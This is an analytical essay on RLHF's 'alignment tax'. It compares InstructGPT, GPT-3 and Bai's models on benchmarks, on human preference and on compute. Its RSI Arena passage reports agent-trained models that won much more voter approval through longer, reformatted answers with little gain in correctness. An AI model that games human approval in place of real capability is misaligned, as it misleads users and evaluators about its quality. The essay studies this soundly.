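The alignment tax is the drop in scores caused by feedback training, so it is measured by comparing the 1.3B InstructGPT with the 1.3B GPT-3. Of the 16 scores, eight went up with training and eight went down. Losing to the 175B GPT-3 doesn't show an alignment tax, since a 1.3B model would normally lose to one 135 times its size.

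Some of the losses may come from how the team scored answers. It cut each answer off at the first line break and, on the reading tests, compared it with a short reference. A model that has learned to write full sentences can therefore lose points for a correct answer. The small model's SQuADv2 score fell from 52.0 to 45.5 without examples but only from 58.9 to 58.3 with them, which suggests the model had mostly stopped answering in the expected format. Translation looks more like a real loss, because the score fell by several points with or without examples.

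The size of the tax also depends on the version of the model. InstructGPT's training mixed in ordinary pretraining text to protect its other abilities, and the plain PPO version did without it:

| 1.3B model | SQuADv2, few-shot | French to English, few-shot | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 0.193 |
| Plain PPO | 48.1 | 21.7 | 0.524 |
| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) | 58.3 | 27.7 | 0.285 |

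Adding pretraining text to PPO training restored the 1.3B model's reading score and much of its translation score, but the model lost most of its gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. The 175B model kept most of its gain, scoring 0.752 with plain PPO and 0.689 with the added text.

### Preference and test scores across seven sizes

Bai and colleagues trained seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. They measured preference by having crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose the better reply at each turn, then converted these choices to Elo scores.

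Before RLHF, the team had trained the models to behave as if their prompt contained sample conversations with a helpful assistant. RLHF then raised their Elo scores by a roughly similar amount at every size, even for models more than fifty times smaller than the 52B one. Larger models still scored higher than smaller ones with the same training.

In the small models, RLHF made crowdworkers like the answers more but made test scores worse. The researchers averaged accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. RLHF lowered this average for the small models, a drop the researchers called a "severe" tax, while the 13B and 52B models improved when tested without worked examples and stayed about the same with them. Programming showed the same split between small and large models.

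The experiment may exaggerate how much feedback training harms small models' performance. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward models were trained on little text like a small model's. The multiple-choice format, which listed the options in the prompt, also tended to hurt small models. Bai's team didn't mix pretraining text into the feedback training, which may be why its small models' scores fell more consistently than the 1.3B InstructGPT's did.

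Feedback training doesn't raise every score for large models either. On Ouyang's 16 scores, the 175B InstructGPT beat the 175B GPT-3 on seven and scored lower on nine.

### How closely preferences track benchmarks

If people usually preferred the model with the higher test scores, a preference would be good evidence of ability even without a test. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. Over 2,000 people compared answers from four Llama 2 chat models, with 7B to 70B parameters, to those of GPT-3.5 in about 13,000 conversations. Most of the 160 benchmark scores correlated strongly with the human ratings.

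But the four models had the same kind of training and differed mainly in size. The larger ones both did better on most tests and pleased people more, so we can infer little from this about how a small model with feedback training compares with a large one without it. Also, with only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. Even among these four, ratings for open question answering and for help with language were unrelated to most benchmarks.

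*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept model size constant and varied the training. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same 30B base model into a chat assistant, choosing their own data and methods. The researchers scored the assistants on 12 capability benchmarks and had people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The benchmark and human rankings correlated at 0.73, and at 0.72 after adjusting for length and formatting.

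Agreement with the votes depended heavily on the kind of benchmark. WildBench, in which a language model grades chat answers, correlated with the votes at 0.95, while AIME, a mathematics competition, correlated at only 0.10. The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten among voters. It sometimes reasoned for so long that it ran out of room, and people received short or forced answers.

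In a second stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 of its own model's contests, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. This stage is closer to the InstructGPT question because it shows what changes when developers train on people's votes. Eight of the ten models improved their style-adjusted rating relative to NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model, and the median gain was 28 points. The median change in benchmark scores was only 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's version.

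The models that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks, and the two changes correlated at −0.19. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points and only 4 points of benchmark progress, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points and lost 18 points of benchmark progress. Much of that loss came from formatting, as most of its answers to one science test no longer ended with the line the scoring program looked for.

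With only ten models, the comparison could have missed a moderate link between the changes in voter preference and in correct answers. The agents also had extra time and could use other data, so the votes weren't the only cause of the changes. Still, the results show that a developer's models can become much more popular with voters without a matching gain in correct answers.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.851 between seven audio models' scores on a full benchmark and users' satisfaction with them, and suggests that users and benchmarks may value different qualities. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), exam scores correlated with human ratings at 0.86, yet people rated the 27B Gemma 2 above GPT-4o.

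Such exceptions are to be expected. If two measures follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the chance that they put a random pair of models in the same order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.85$ this is about 82%, so nearly one pair in five comes out in opposite orders. Reversals are probably more common among famous upsets than among random pairs, since people talk about the upsets because a small model won.

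The tests also need to resemble how the model will be used. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared arena votes on Basque chat models with the models' scores on Basque, English and Spanish benchmarks. The Basque scores correlated with the votes at over 0.80. The correlation for English was not statistically significant, and Spanish showed no correlation on average.

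### Whether reinforcement learning gives small models new abilities

Bai's team asked whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on part of what it could already do. Researchers now often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes a single answer 25 times as likely to be right, but can add only about 8 percentage points to pass@128. If the trained model's lead over the original disappears as the number of attempts grows, the training has mostly made an existing ability more reliable.

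*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Several later studies suggest that this explanation fits small models best:

| Study | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) | 1.5B and 3B: accuracy rose, pass@k at large $k$ did not | Not tested |
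| *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) | 1.5B: lead narrowed over 16 attempts | 7B to 9B: lead stayed wide |
| *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) | 7B: base model caught up on AIME | 32B: trained model stayed ahead on AIME |

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@k of 1.5B models that solve mathematics problems using code, compared with supervised versions of the same models. The improvement was largest when the models had few attempts. Learning to use a tool well may extend what a small model can do. Pass@k also depends on the text-generation settings, and with hundreds of attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer, some successes may be luck.

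The reasoning studies mostly rewarded correct answers, while InstructGPT's training rewarded outputs that raters were likely to prefer, so there is even less reason to think this training extended what a 1.3B model could solve. But greater reliability matters to users, who normally see one answer.

### From "preferred" to a negative alignment tax

OpenAI announced in January 2022 that raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, and in the next sentence that it had not needed to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. A reader could easily conclude that the small model matched GPT-3's abilities, or that alignment had improved them. The argument for a negative alignment tax has four premises:

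1. Raters preferred the small model's answers.
2. Raters prefer the answers of the more capable model.
3. Human feedback caused the preference.
4. A model that beats a much larger one has lost nothing in training.

The raters' preference is well supported for requests like the ones tested. The evidence comes from a particular group of customers and contractors, but the preference held up with prompts written for GPT-3, with new raters, and against GPT-3 when it was given worked examples.

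The link between preference and capability is much weaker. GPT-3 led on all 16 test scores, and raters often miss factual errors. The best defense of the raters, and a fair one, is that customers rarely asked for the skills in these tests, and that an ability is of little use to people who can't use it through an ordinary request. But this defense makes "capable" mean "useful for these requests", and the alignment tax concerns performance on other tasks.

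Crediting human feedback raises a different problem, because the small model also learned from written demonstrations. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3B model trained only on demonstrations scored 0.267, most of the way from GPT-3's 0.193 to InstructGPT's 0.285. This doesn't undermine claims about the alignment tax, because demonstrations are part of the alignment procedure too, and the tax is the performance lost over the whole procedure, whichever step causes the loss.

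The last premise is false, because the 1.3B InstructGPT got worse at translation and raters still preferred it to a larger model. Half of its scores rose, though, and some of the losses nearly vanished with worked examples. This supports a low alignment tax, as Ouyang's team claimed, but not a negative one.

Bai's 13B and 52B models provide better evidence for a negative tax, because they scored higher after RLHF on most of the tests that gave no worked examples. The 52B model also wrote correct programs more often after RLHF, even when allowed up to 100 attempts. But these gains were modest, and a prompt with a couple of coding examples helped the base model slightly more than RLHF did.

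### The hundredfold claim

Ouyang's team claimed that RLHF helped users more than making a model a hundred times larger did. It therefore suggested that, for the time being, aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones, at least for its customers' language tasks.

The amounts of computation support this. Training with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days, 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, or 0.13%. These figures leave out the contractors' work, but the team wrote that collecting the data also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had.

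All three figures are for 175B models, so they don't show how much compute went into training the small model that raters preferred. It must have been far less than GPT-3's. If pretraining compute is proportional to model size, the 1.3B base model took about 27 petaflop/s-days. Feedback training added more, including the compute for running two 6B networks alongside the small model.

Feedback training is inexpensive, which is a good reason to add it to any model, but it doesn't replace size. On TruthfulQA, going from 1.3B to 175B parameters without feedback raised the score by about 6 points, and InstructGPT's training raised the 1.3B model's score by about 9 points. Doing both raised it by 50 points. On HellaSwag, the training added almost nothing to the small model's score, while the increase in size added 23 points.

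*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* shows that the multiplier depends heavily on the task. It reports a 3,900-fold gain only for following instructions, a gain of over 130-fold on some other language tests, and no gain on many others. Extra pretraining usually helps across a wide range of tasks, whereas a technique applied afterward often helps with only some.

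The claim therefore has to be limited to customers' tasks. A business that wanted help with advertisements and story ideas in 2022 had good reason to choose the 1.3B InstructGPT over plain GPT-3, especially since it used less than a hundredth of the computing per token. But the 1.3B GPT-3, given a few worked examples, would have been better for translating French documents, and a larger model would have been better still.
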